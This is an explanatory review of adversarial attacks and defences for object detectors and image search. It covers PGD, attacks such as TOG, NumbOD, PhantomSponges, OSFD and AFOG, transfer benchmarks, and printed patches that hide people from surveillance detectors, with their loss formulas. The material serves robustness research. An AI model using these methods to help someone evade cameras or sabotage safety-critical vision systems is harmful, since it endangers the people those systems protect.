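# Adversarial attacks and defences for object detection and instance search

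## Object detection, instance search and adversarial examples

Object detection finds the objects in an image and labels each one by kind. Instance search looks through a large collection for other images of one particular object. Neural networks now do both, in uses including driving, video surveillance and online shopping. These networks share a weakness that researchers first found in image classifiers. Someone can deliberately alter an image, often too faintly for a person to notice, so that the network gives a wrong output. An input altered this way is called an adversarial example.

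Most of what researchers know about adversarial examples comes from image classification, which is a simpler task than object detection. Everingham, Eslami and colleagues distinguish the two in their description of the PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) challenge, an annual competition with a public set of labelled photographs. Classification means deciding whether an image contains any instance of a class such as "car", while detection means locating the instances. A classifier can therefore output one label for the whole image, but a detector has to output a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score, and the number of boxes needed isn't known beforehand.

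### One image through a detector

*Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) introduced RetinaNet, a simple object detector. Its backbone, a network usually pretrained on image classification, turns an image's pixels into features, which are grids of numbers where each cell describes one region of the image. RetinaNet uses five of these grids. The finest has a cell for every 8 pixels in each direction and the coarsest has one for every 128, so the detector can handle both a distant pedestrian and a nearby bus in a street photograph. Each cell has nine anchors, which are template boxes in three sizes and three shapes. An 800 by 800 pixel photograph therefore has about 120,000 anchors.

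The next stage, the detection head, is a pair of small networks in RetinaNet. One computes a probability for every class at every anchor. The other computes four numbers that shift and stretch each anchor to fit a nearby object. Nearly all the anchors lie on road, wall or sky, and their scores are close to zero. RetinaNet discards every score under a confidence threshold of 0.05 and keeps at most the 1,000 best per grid.

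That still leaves many boxes around the same car. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. For each class, it keeps the box with the highest confidence and deletes the others that overlap it by more than a set amount. It then repeats this with the most confident remaining box until every box has been kept or deleted (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*).

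RetinaNet is a one-stage detector, which predicts classes and boxes in a single pass over a dense grid of locations. A two-stage detector, such as Faster R-CNN, first selects one or two thousand regions that probably contain an object, then classifies and refines each one. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, short for "detection transformer". Detectors of this type have a fixed number of learned slots, called object queries, each of which outputs either one labelled box or "no object".

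DETR needs no NMS because an algorithm pairs each real object with exactly one slot during training and the loss pushes all the other slots towards "no object", so a second box on the same car counts as an error. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most detectors built on convolutional networks still rely on NMS, but its own convolutional model can run without it. The model's default head outputs at most 300 detections and skips NMS, while a second head produces 8,400 candidates, runs NMS on them, and is usually slightly more accurate. An attack that works by confusing NMS has no NMS step to target in the default mode.

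### Scoring the boxes

A predicted box almost never matches the true one exactly, so benchmarks need a rule for "close enough". The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\text{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{\text{area}(A\cap B)}{\text{area}(A\cup B)}$$

Suppose a car fills a box of 100 by 100 pixels, and the detector outputs a box of the right size but shifted 30 pixels sideways. The shared area is 70 × 100 = 7,000 and the combined area is 20,000 − 7,000 = 13,000, which gives an IoU of 0.54. With the common threshold of 0.5, the detection counts as correct. If the shift is 40 pixels, the areas are 6,000 and 14,000 and the IoU is 0.43, so the result counts as two errors, a false detection and a missed car.

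Average precision (AP) combines these judgements into a score. The evaluator sorts all detections of a class by confidence, from highest to lowest, and computes precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects found so far) at each point in the list. AP is the precision averaged over the whole range of recall. It reaches 100% only if the detector finds every object and ranks all correct detections above any false ones. AP50 is AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, averaged over classes unless a single class is named. The COCO benchmark's main score is stricter because it averages AP over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

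AP50 is a coarse measure of an attack's effect. An attack that shifts every box by 30% of its width may not lower the detector's AP50 at all, though a robot arm reaching for the object might well miss it.

### One query through instance search

Suppose someone photographs a carved doorway and wants to find other pictures of it. *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack* (Tolias, Radenovic and Chum, 2019) describes the usual steps. The system resizes the photograph so that its longer side has a fixed length, and a convolutional network turns it into a grid of features, much as a detector's backbone does. A pooling step reduces the grid to a single vector, for example by taking the largest value of each feature across the picture. The system then scales the vector to length 1. This final vector, called the descriptor, represents the image in the rest of the search.

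The collection's images already have descriptors. The system compares the query's descriptor with each of these by taking their inner product, which is the cosine of the angle between them if both vectors have length 1. It then ranks the images from most to least similar. Some systems also reorder the top of the list by comparing descriptors of small regions. Because search doesn't need fixed classes, *Visual Product Search Benchmark* (2026) favours it over classification when the objects are very numerous and keep changing.

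Instance search is much stricter than category search, because a search for churches can return any church, but a search for Notre-Dame must return Notre-Dame. *Indexing Multimodal Language Models for Large-scale Image Retrieval* (2026) includes a prompt for a model that compares pairs of images, which requires the "exact same landmark, building, or architectural detail" and rules out buildings that merely look similar. Mass-produced goods need a convention for what counts as the same instance. In *ILIAS*, Kordopatis-Zilos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) treat all indistinguishable objects as one instance, including two copies of the same mug.

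Their benchmark indicates how hard the task is without an attacker. It mixes pictures of 1,000 objects with roughly 100 million unrelated images and scores the top 1,000 results for each query by mean average precision, which applies the idea of AP to ranked lists. The best single model in 2025 scored 31.3%, while standard models from ten years earlier scored as low as 1.3%.

### Adversarial examples as an optimisation problem

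Training a network means adjusting its parameters θ to make a loss L(θ, x, y) small, where x is an image, y is the correct answer and L grows as the output gets worse. An attacker leaves θ alone and changes the image to make the loss large:

$$\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Here δ is the perturbation (the list of changes to the pixel values), and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. Without S the problem would be trivial, because the attacker could replace a photograph of a dog with one of a cat. A search system outputs no label, so the attacker targets the descriptor instead.

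Nobody can solve this maximisation exactly for a large network, so attackers climb towards a solution in small steps. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), for which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made the case in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\text{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\right)\right)$$

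Here $x^t$ is the image after t steps. For each pixel value, the gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which the loss rises and how steeply. The function sgn keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly the step size α. The projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ then moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. The method is called "descent" because it descends the negative of the loss, which raises the loss itself. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step as large as the limit allows.

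Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, attack detectors with 20 PGD steps. Each step is a quarter of the maximum permitted change, which did the most damage of the four step sizes they tried. If the maximum is 8 levels on the usual 0–255 scale, a pixel value of 120 moves 2 levels at a time and stays between 112 and 128. It can reach either limit in four steps, and the remaining 16 steps let it move back if the gradient changes sign.

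There is good evidence, though not proof, that PGD gets close to the true maximum loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss could exist.

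### What the attacker may change and know

The perturbation budget ε sets the size of S. An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to ε. An ℓ2 budget limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes to ε, so the attacker can spread the change over many pixels or concentrate it on a few. Researchers usually scale pixel values to between 0 and 1, so ℓ∞ budgets appear as fractions such as 8/255.

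An ℓ2 budget is hard to interpret without the image size. On the 32 by 32 colour images of CIFAR-10, a standard classification dataset, a budget of 0.5 spread evenly changes each pixel value by about 2.3/255. On the 800 by 800 street photograph, the same budget changes each value by less than 0.1/255.

Real attackers have no reason to stay within either kind of limit. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that such limits match real threats poorly. They defend the limits anyway, because a network that fails against these small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions, and because a precise limit makes a defence's claims testable. But a network that resists faint noise may still be fooled by an adversarial patch, a visible pattern confined to one area, where the pixels can take any value.

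The budget is part of what Carlini and colleagues call a threat model, which also covers the attacker's goal and knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can compute the gradients that PGD needs. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the model's internals and must either send it images and observe the outputs or build the attack on a substitute model. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters. Carlini and colleagues say a defence should be tested against attackers who know how it works, following the principle from cryptography that only a replaceable key should need to stay secret.

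*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of that defence and limited only by the threat model. Such attacks are needed largely because of gradient masking. Some defences make the gradients useless, for instance by rounding pixel values so that a tiny change has no effect. PGD then stalls, even though adversarial examples still exist. An attacker who knows about the masking can recover a usable direction from queries or from a different loss function.

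Trying an adaptive attack does not guarantee a sound test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen out of thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, even though the inventors had attempted adaptive evaluations. No single strategy worked on all thirteen. A robustness figure from an off-the-shelf attack therefore deserves very little weight.

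### Adversarial training

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, in which the defender trains the model on adversarial examples made against it. Mądry and colleagues wrote it for a classifier as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack described earlier. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, except that it uses the loss on the attacked images, averaged (𝔼) over images and labels from the data D. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch against the current parameters, updates the parameters to classify the altered images correctly, and repeats with fresh attacks. Ten PGD steps per batch add about ten forward and backward passes through the network to every update.

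Even in classification, adversarial training gives only partial robustness and lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks. Bunzel (2026) surveyed 186 adversarially trained classifiers in *VanillaBench*. The most robust on CIFAR-10 classifies 75.28% of images correctly under a standard set of strong attacks at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. On unaltered images it gets 93.6%, 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier. On ImageNet, a far larger set of photographs, the 30 models average 46.7% under attack at half that budget. They average 73.1% on unaltered images, about 8.5 points below ordinary training on matching architectures.

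### Attack transfer and robustness transfer

The literature uses "transfer" for two unrelated things, and the difference matters a good deal for detectors. One is attack transfer, in which an attack made on one model also succeeds against a different model. A black-box attacker with a substitute model hopes for this. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish several degrees of attack transfer. The target may differ only in its input resolution or training data, have another backbone, or be another kind of detector. Transfer to another kind of detector tends to be difficult.

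Robustness transfer, in which a model trained to be robust on one task stays robust when reused for another, helps the defender. Since detectors usually start from a classification backbone, a defender can use an adversarially pre-trained backbone, one that had adversarial training on classification first, and test whether the detector becomes more robust. Li and colleagues distinguish this from an earlier result by Salman and co-workers, who found that robust ImageNet classifiers gave better accuracy on *clean* images when reused for other classification datasets. That finding concerns how useful the features are and doesn't show how the reused models perform under attack.

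### Why detectors are harder to defend

A classifier gives one answer for an image, while RetinaNet, with the 80 COCO classes, computes nearly ten million class scores for the street photograph. One false score above the threshold can be enough to make it detect a pedestrian who isn't there. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* that an attack on a classifier either succeeds or fails, whereas an attack on a detector can make an object vanish, change its label, move its box, add false objects or slow the detector down.

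The training loss has more than one part as well. For an image with K objects, Li and colleagues add up two penalties per object:

$$L_d=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(\ell_i^{\text{label}}+\ell_i^{\text{box}}\right)$$

Here $\ell_i^{\text{label}}$ grows when the detector gives object $i$ a wrong label, and $\ell_i^{\text{box}}$ grows when it places the box badly. Some detectors add a third term for whether a box contains an object. An attacker can maximise any of these terms or a mixture, so a defender using adversarial training must choose which attack to train against. This choice barely arises for a classifier because it has a single loss.

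Non-maximum suppression (NMS) runs after the network has finished and usually plays no part in training. An attacker can exploit its overlap rule directly, for example by shrinking the predicted boxes until they no longer overlap, so that NMS keeps all the duplicates.

Adversarial training also needs a lot of data, and labelled data for object detection is limited because bounding boxes are slow to draw by hand. The usual PASCAL VOC training set has 16,551 images, compared with more than a million in ImageNet. Progress is hard to measure too. Winter and colleagues found that papers on attacking and defending detectors differ so much in their datasets, success measures and ways of limiting the perturbation that comparing them thoroughly is nearly impossible.

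## Perturbations spread over the whole image

An attacker who can slightly change every pixel must first decide what the detector should get wrong. The attacker exploits a different loss term or processing step for each kind of failure.

To make a car vanish, the attacker lowers its class scores below the confidence threshold. Some detectors also compute an objectness score, the probability that a box contains any object at all, and the attacker can lower that instead. In a fabrication attack, the attacker raises the scores of boxes on empty road until the detector reports cars that don't exist. Most of the attacks in the survey by Nguyen and colleagues change class scores in one of these ways.

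Mislabelling leaves the box in place and changes its label. If the attacker wants a particular wrong label, $y_{\text{target}}$, the usual objective combines two losses:

$$\max_{\delta\in S}\left[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-L(\theta,x+\delta,y_{\text{target}})\right]$$

The first term pushes the output away from "car" and the second pulls it towards, say, "boat".

An attacker can shift boxes by maximising the box loss or by exploiting NMS. Winter and colleagues describe ShiftAttack as raising the confidence of badly placed boxes so that NMS keeps them and deletes the well-placed ones. An attacker can also slow the detector down by creating many extra boxes for NMS to process. If any failure will do, the attacker can maximise the whole training loss, which is known as a random-output attack.

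### Attacks with full access

Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), from 2017, was one of the first attacks designed for detectors. It targets two-stage detectors and raises the score of a wrong label above that of the right one. Targeted Adversarial Objectness Gradient attacks (TOG), from 2020, are a family of attacks that use the same procedure with different losses to cause several kinds of detector failure.

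The choice of loss strongly affects the measured damage. Nguyen and colleagues ran three versions of TOG on YOLOv3, a widely used one-stage detector, with a budget of 10/255 and ten steps. AP fell from 52.8% to 21.7% with the random-output version, to 32.1% with vanishing and to 38.3% with fabrication. Part of that gap comes from how AP is calculated, since a fabricated box lowers it only if it outranks correct ones.

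More recent white-box attacks go after labels and boxes together. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NumbOD*, first select the predicted boxes that best fit each object. They then pull both corners of each box towards the top-left corner of the image, while minimising

$$J_{\text{cls}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\log c_n^{\text{true}}-\log c_n^{\text{background}}\right)$$

where $c_n^{\text{true}}$ is the score of the correct class for box $n$ and $c_n^{\text{background}}$ is its background score. A further term steers the noise into fine texture, where it is harder to see. At 8/255, the attack left nine detectors with an AP50 between 0.3% and 5.5% on COCO. Deformable DETR, a later version of DETR, dropped from 60.8% to 1.7%.

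Such specialised designs may not be necessary when the attacker has full access. In the same tests, plain PGD cut Faster R-CNN's score from 51.0% to 4.0%, which made the detector useless. DAG (3.4%), TOG (8.9%) and NumbOD (0.4%) did the same.

A detector is much harder to attack without access to its internals, even if the attacker has another implementation of the same architecture. Winter and colleagues used TOG's implementation of YOLOv3 to make random-output perturbations, which cut that model's AP50 from 78.7% to 1.9%. They then gave the same images to another implementation of YOLOv3, whose AP50 fell only from 75.8% to 59.5%.

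### Overloading non-maximum suppression

Daedalus (2021) fabricates objects by raising the confidence of the predicted boxes and shrinking them until they stop overlapping. Suppose a detector outputs two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels for one car, with centres 10 pixels apart horizontally. Their IoU is 9,000/11,000 = 0.82, so NMS deletes one. If the attack shrinks both to 8 by 8 pixels around the same centres, they no longer overlap and NMS keeps both. Across a whole image, this produces densely packed false detections.

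PhantomSponges (2023) exploits the same weakness to slow detection down. When few boxes overlap, NMS has to compare nearly every pair, so ten times as many boxes can mean a hundred times as many comparisons. The attacker tries to preserve the original detections while adding many phantom ones. The attack is also universal, meaning the attacker computes one perturbation from a set of training images and adds it to every later image. This perturbation is somewhat weaker than one computed for each image, but the attacker has nothing left to compute when a new image arrives.

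AP50 is a poor measure of such an attack because it doesn't reflect delay. In Winter and colleagues' tests, PhantomSponges reduced the AP50 of YOLOv3, the model used to create the noise, by only 16.0%. It also reduced DETR's AP50 by 18.4%, although DETR has no NMS, so the noise must also harm detection in ways that don't depend on NMS.

### Attacks through surrogate models

Context-Aware Transfer Attack (CAA), from 2022, combines several surrogates (a black-box attacker's substitute models) with knowledge of which objects usually appear together. To make a detector mistake a car for a boat, the attacker might also make it label nearby objects as things found on water. CAA picks these helper objects from a graph of how often classes occur together.

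EBAD (2023), an ensemble-based black-box attack, also tries to force a chosen label. It minimises a weighted sum of the attack losses on M surrogates:

$$L_{\text{ensemble}}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\alpha_m L_{\text{adv}}(x+\delta,y;\theta_m),\qquad \sum_{m=1}^{M}\alpha_m=1$$

The attacker sends the perturbed image to the victim model, observes the result, adjusts the weights $\alpha_m$ and tries again. Nguyen and colleagues call this a black-box attack, but Winter and colleagues call it grey-box because the adjustment uses the victim's loss, which a real service would rarely reveal.

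Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion (OSFD), from 2024, needs only one surrogate model. It suppresses the features that matter most to the detector and amplifies the features around them, which produces false detections. Data augmentation during the attack helps the perturbation work on other models. Distorting features may also help, since detectors with very different heads can still rely on similar features, but this explanation is plausible rather than established.

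### Attacks built for transformers

DETR and its successors use attention, an operation in which each location in the image collects information from other locations. For location $t$, the network computes a score $Z_{ts}$ for every location $s$, converts the scores into positive weights $A_{ts}$ that sum to 1, and outputs a weighted average of the vectors $v_s$ that represent those locations:

$$o_t=\sum_s A_{ts}v_s$$

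AFOG (Attention-Focused Offensive Gradient), from 2025, attacks these detectors through their detection loss. The "attention" in its name refers to a map the attack learns, which concentrates the perturbation on the most vulnerable parts of the image. The detector's own attention often collapses, but only as a by-product.

*Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) uses that collapse as its objective. The attack selects the locations inside detected boxes, defines corrupted scores $Z^*$ for them, and uses PGD to minimise the mean squared difference between $Z(x+\delta)$ and $Z^*$. It does not use the detection loss. In one version, called dispersion, all the target scores are zero, which makes every weight equal, so each object location receives the same average of the whole image. Another version, re-ranking, reverses the order of the scores, so that a location attends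 least to whatever it originally attended to most.

With full access to the model, both attacks remove most of the detector's accuracy. At 8/255 and ten steps, AFOG reduced DETR from 42.1% to 4.1% on COCO's stricter AP, and dispersion reduced it to 0.97%. Random noise of the same size left 39.9%. With Swin-L, a large transformer backbone, DETR's more accurate successor DINO dropped from 56.8% to 7.3% under AFOG and to 1.44% under re-ranking, the most effective of four versions. Dispersion left 4.7%, and randomly shuffling the scores left 9.2%, a weaker attack than AFOG.

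A bigger model gave little protection. Jayasundara and colleagues used the dispersion attack on DINO with six backbones. Under attack, the five versions with 48 to 241 million parameters scored between 4.0% and 5.8%, with no clear relation to size. The sixth, with more than a billion parameters, fell from 62.1% to 11.6%.

### A common benchmark

To compare these attacks, Winter and colleagues ran CAA, EBAD, OSFD and PhantomSponges on seven detectors under the same conditions. The detectors were trained on COCO and tested on images from PASCAL VOC 2007, whose classes also appear in COCO. The benchmark includes no whole-image vanishing attack because no recent one had public code.

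They added two scores to AP50 to separate errors of place from errors of label. APloc is AP50 with all classes merged into one, so a correctly placed box counts even if its label is wrong. The classification success ratio (CSR) looks at each real object, takes the most confident box that overlaps it enough, and checks the label:

$$\text{CSR}=\frac{\text{objects with a well-placed, correctly labelled box}}{\text{all real objects}}$$

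An EBAD attack made on YOLOv3 cut that detector's CSR by 51.0% but its APloc by only 19.5%, as one would expect when the target is labels.

APloc and CSR are not completely separate measures. An object with no well-placed box counts as a failure in CSR too, so a vanishing attack lowers both scores. CSR also ignores false detections. Under OSFD, YOLOv3's APloc fell from 79.6% to 5.2%, but its CSR was still 25.6%. About a quarter of the objects still had a good box with the right label, which means many false boxes must have outranked the good ones.

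FCOS and Mask R-CNN have identical published APloc and CSR values in every column, almost certainly because of a copying error, so AP50 is safer for comparing architectures. The table gives the percentage of its original AP50 that each detector lost, with the surrogate in brackets for OSFD and EBAD. The CAA and EBAD results are for ε = 30.

| Detector (backbone) | AP50 without attack | OSFD (YOLOv3) | OSFD (Mask R-CNN) | EBAD (YOLOv3) | CAA |
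|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (Darknet-53) | 75.8 | 91.3 | 67.3 | 74.5 | 92.1 |
| FCOS (ResNet-50) | 78.9 | 92.6 | 88.7 | 39.0 | 41.2 |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) | 79.3 | 90.7 | 89.8 | 72.5 | 95.7 |
| DETR (ResNet-50) | 80.3 | 89.5 | 89.8 | 53.9 | 54.7 |
| Mask R-CNN (Swin-T) | 86.9 | 85.5 | 99.4 | 17.1 | 15.8 |
| YOLOX-l (CSPNet) | 87.5 | 84.3 | 76.1 | 12.1 | 10.6 |
| DINO (Swin-L) | 89.6 | 27.3 | 40.2 | 4.5 | 3.8 |

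CAA and EBAD both use YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN as surrogates, so their high figures on those two detectors do not measure transfer. OSFD is far stronger on the other five detectors. It takes 44 seconds per image, compared with 17 for EBAD and 84 for CAA.

### How visible the noise is

Comparing attacks fairly also requires measuring how much they change the image. The ℓ∞ limit covers only the largest change to any pixel value, and papers apply it inconsistently. EBAD's ε limits the final change, while CAA's limits the change at each step. With ε = 10, CAA's largest change averaged 44 levels on the 0–255 scale.

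Winter and colleagues recommend LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) as a better guide to what people notice. It passes the original and the altered image through a network trained on classification and measures the distance between their internal features. A higher score means a more visible change. They looked at the images and suggest that changes are hard to see below about 0.2 and clearly visible above 0.3, but they ran no formal study with viewers.

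Their main example is OSFD, which had the smallest maximum change of any attack, 7 levels, but an LPIPS score of about 0.2, against 0.11 for EBAD with a maximum of 10. This comparison is flawed because OSFD resizes images, and they measured the 7 levels at the attack's own resolution but LPIPS after resizing back. VOC photographs are about 500 pixels on the longer side, so changes of at most 7 levels can't add up to an ℓ2 distance above roughly 6,100, but the reported average for OSFD made on YOLOv3 is 8,256. Resizing must also have altered the pixels, which may account for some of the LPIPS score.

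CAA and EBAD are a clearer example, because the ℓ∞ limit ranks them in the wrong order. CAA at ε = 10 had a largest change of 44 levels and an LPIPS of 0.13, while EBAD at ε = 30 had a largest change of only 30 levels but an LPIPS of 0.40. The ℓ2 distance ranks them correctly and mostly agrees with LPIPS elsewhere, so it may be the more sensible limit for an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed. By the same scale, the EBAD and CAA perturbations in the table above are visible, and OSFD did more damage with less visible noise.

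### Do attacks transfer to transformers?

Winter and colleagues conclude that current attacks transfer poorly from convolutional detectors to transformers, but their results support this for DINO with Swin-L and not for DETR or Mask R-CNN with Swin-T. Under OSFD made on YOLOv3, DINO lost 27.3% of its AP50, falling to 65%. DETR, also a transformer detector, lost 89.5%, falling to about 8%. Mask R-CNN with Swin-T, a small transformer backbone from the same family as DINO's, lost 85.5%.

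The results for EBAD and CAA don't support a divide between convolutional and transformer models either. Both attacks did less damage to YOLOX, which is convolutional, than to Mask R-CNN with Swin-T. The damage is more closely related to a detector's accuracy without an attack. The three detectors that scored above 85% without an attack lost much less than the rest.

Winter and colleagues suggest that YOLOX and DINO benefited partly from never serving as surrogates. That can't explain much, because FCOS and DETR never served as surrogates either and OSFD severely degraded both. The choice of surrogate did matter for DINO. OSFD reduced its performance by 15.4% when made on Faster R-CNN and by 40.2% when made on Mask R-CNN with Swin-T.

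DINO with Swin-L differs from the other six in size, accuracy, training and detection head, so the benchmark doesn't show which of these makes it resistant. Jayasundara and colleagues made perturbations on DETR and tested them on DINO with a small convolutional backbone, ResNet-50. Its AP on COCO fell from 49.2% to 12.2% with their own attack and to 17.8% with AFOG, so DINO's design alone evidently doesn't stop transferred attacks. The large backbone and its training are likelier sources of the resistance, but this isn't proven, because DETR is also a transformer detector and had the same type of backbone, which probably made transfer easier.

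Older attacks show the same contrast between DETR and the large DINO. Jayasundara and colleagues cite earlier results for GHFD, which was made on surrogate models and had twice the budget of their own attack. It reduced DETR's score from 42.1% to 12.7%, but that of DINO with Swin-L only from 56.8% to 42.3%.

Transfer in the opposite direction, from transformers to convolutional detectors, is partial. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu, 2024) defines the transfer rate as the AP lost by the new model divided by the AP lost by the model used to make the attack. PGD perturbations made on DETR had rates of 106% to 109% on three other versions of DETR, so they did slightly more damage there than on the original. On Faster R-CNN, the rate was 55% with COCO images and 78% with KITTI, a set of driving scenes. The paper calls this limited transfer,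 but an attack that keeps more than half its damage on an unknown architecture is still fairly effective.

Resizing can also weaken an attack. Winter and colleagues considered AFOG for their benchmark but left it out after a white-box test on DETR. DETR's AP50 on the attacked images was 13.2% at the size the attack used, but 66.6% after they resized the images to the original dimensions. This is compatible with AFOG's good transfer from DETR to DINO if the images were not resized between the two models. An attacker who has to submit an ordinary image file may not be able to avoid resizing.

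A detector that resists transferred attacks isn't necessarily robust to other attacks. DINO with Swin-L keeps most of its accuracy against noise made on other detectors but almost none against noise made on itself. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar gap in a convolutional model, a YOLOv3 with a small MobileNet backbone. Of the seven detectors they tested, it lost the most to EBAD when it was its own surrogate (43.4%) and the least when the other six were the surrogates (4.4% on average).

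### Detectors with vision-language pretraining

Some recent detectors learn from images paired with text and can look for objects that a user names. Nguyen and colleagues tested two of them, GLIP and Grounding DINO, in a transfer study of 26 detectors. They made EBAD perturbations with a budget of 10/255 on four convolutional surrogates. DETR lost 25.5% of its AP50. GLIP lost 10.5% with Swin-T and 6.3% with Swin-L, and Grounding DINO lost 9.1% with Swin-T and 6.1% with the larger Swin-B.

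Random noise of the same maximum size caused losses of 2.9% and 2.5% on Grounding DINO, so roughly a third or more of even these small losses didn't depend on the attack's design. Adding GLIP as a surrogate didn't help much. Perturbations made on YOLOv3 and GLIP did slightly less damage to Grounding DINO than those made on the four convolutional models.

Training on text may not explain the resistance. The large version of RTMDet, a recent convolutional detector trained without text, lost 9.9%, about as little as GLIP with Swin-T. Within both GLIP and Grounding DINO, the version with the larger backbone lost less, which fits the pattern of DINO with Swin-L. Larger versions often get more training data, so the effects of size and data are hard to separate here too.

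Detection of small objects, such as a distant pedestrian seen by a car's camera, suffers more than the averages show. On COCO's stricter AP, GLIP with Swin-L lost 16.1% on objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels and 4.3% on large ones.

EBAD is also a lenient test, because it tries to force particular wrong labels and wasn't designed to lower AP. In the benchmark by Winter and colleagues, YOLOX lost 12.1% to EBAD and 84.3% to OSFD, with both attacks made on YOLOv3. A loss of 6% to 10% under EBAD therefore doesn't show that GLIP or Grounding DINO would withstand a stronger transferred attack.

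## Patches, clothing and other attacks on the physical scene

Noise spread over a whole image only works if the attacker can edit the image file. Someone who wants to hide from a surveillance camera usually can't do that, but can choose what to wear or hold in front of it. In a physical attack, the attacker therefore picks a limited area, such as a poster, a T-shirt or a car roof, and can put any printable pattern there, however noticeable.

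A printed pattern has to work under conditions the attacker doesn't control. The distance, angle and light vary, the printer shifts the colours, and the camera blurs the details. The same print also has to work on every video frame, so the pattern must be universal.

### The patch objective

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed a patch that hides a person who holds it in front of their body. Later papers call the method AdvPatch, and many of them reuse its objective. The target was YOLOv2, a one-stage detector. The optimiser changes the patch's pixels to minimise

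$$L = L_{\text{obj}}+\alpha L_{\text{nps}}+\beta L_{\text{tv}}$$

where α and β set the weight of the second and third terms.

$L_{\text{obj}}$ is the highest objectness score the detector outputs anywhere in the image. The maximum makes more sense than the average because one high-scoring box is enough to reveal the person. When the highest score falls below another box's, that box becomes the next target.

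$L_{\text{nps}}$, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer can't produce. For each pixel $p$ of the patch $P$, it takes the distance to the nearest colour $c$ in a set $C$ of printable colours:

$$L_{\text{nps}}=\sum_{p\in P}\ \min_{c\in C}|p-c|$$

$L_{\text{tv}}$, the total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$L_{\text{tv}}=\sum_{p\in P}\sqrt{(p-p_{\text{right}})^2+(p-p_{\text{below}})^2}$$

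Here $p_{\text{right}}$ and $p_{\text{below}}$ are the pixels immediately to the right of $p$ and below it. The term favours smooth patches with larger blocks of colour. Pixel-sized noise would be useless to the attacker anyway, because it would blur into a flat tone at a distance. A defence therefore can't rely on a physical patch looking like random noise.

Thys and colleagues pasted their patches onto photographs of pedestrians and measured what percentage of the people YOLOv2 had detected without a patch it still detected with one. The best patch, which minimised the objectness score, reduced this to 26.5%, compared with 87.1% for a patch of random noise. Minimising the "person" score instead was much less effective, and YOLOv2 still detected 77.6%. Lowering that score tends to make the detector assign the person to another class, and one patch trained partly to lower it came to resemble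 a teddy bear.

The evidence for the printed patch is weaker. Thys and colleagues filmed people holding it and judged that it worked quite well, but they gave no success rate. The patch had to be in the right position on the body, and it transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN.

### Averaging over transformations

To make a patch survive changes in the scene, attackers use expectation over transformation (EOT), a method that Athalye and co-workers introduced for 3D-printed objects. Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, write it as

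$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D,\ t\sim T}\left[L(\theta,A(\delta,x,t),y)\right]$$

Here δ is the patch, $t$ is a random transformation such as a rotation or a change of size or brightness, and $A$ pastes the transformed patch onto the image $x$. At each step, the attacker samples new images and transformations and adjusts the patch to raise the loss on them. Thys and colleagues use the same procedure but minimise their own loss.

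The attacker has to guess which changes to include in $T$, and the method offers no protection against those left out. Thys and colleagues always placed their patch at the centre of the person during training, and most of its failures on the test photographs occurred when it was off-centre.

A patch designed to work on many images is also weaker on each one. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured this on simulated aerial images, using a segmentation model, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. When they fitted a separate patch to each of 24 images without printing constraints, the model lost 47.0% of the vehicle's pixels outside the patch. A single patch trained to work on all vehicles removed only 6.5% on the same images. Strong results from a patch fitted to one image may therefore be a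 poor guide to how well a reusable printed patch would work.

### Hiding, appearing and placement

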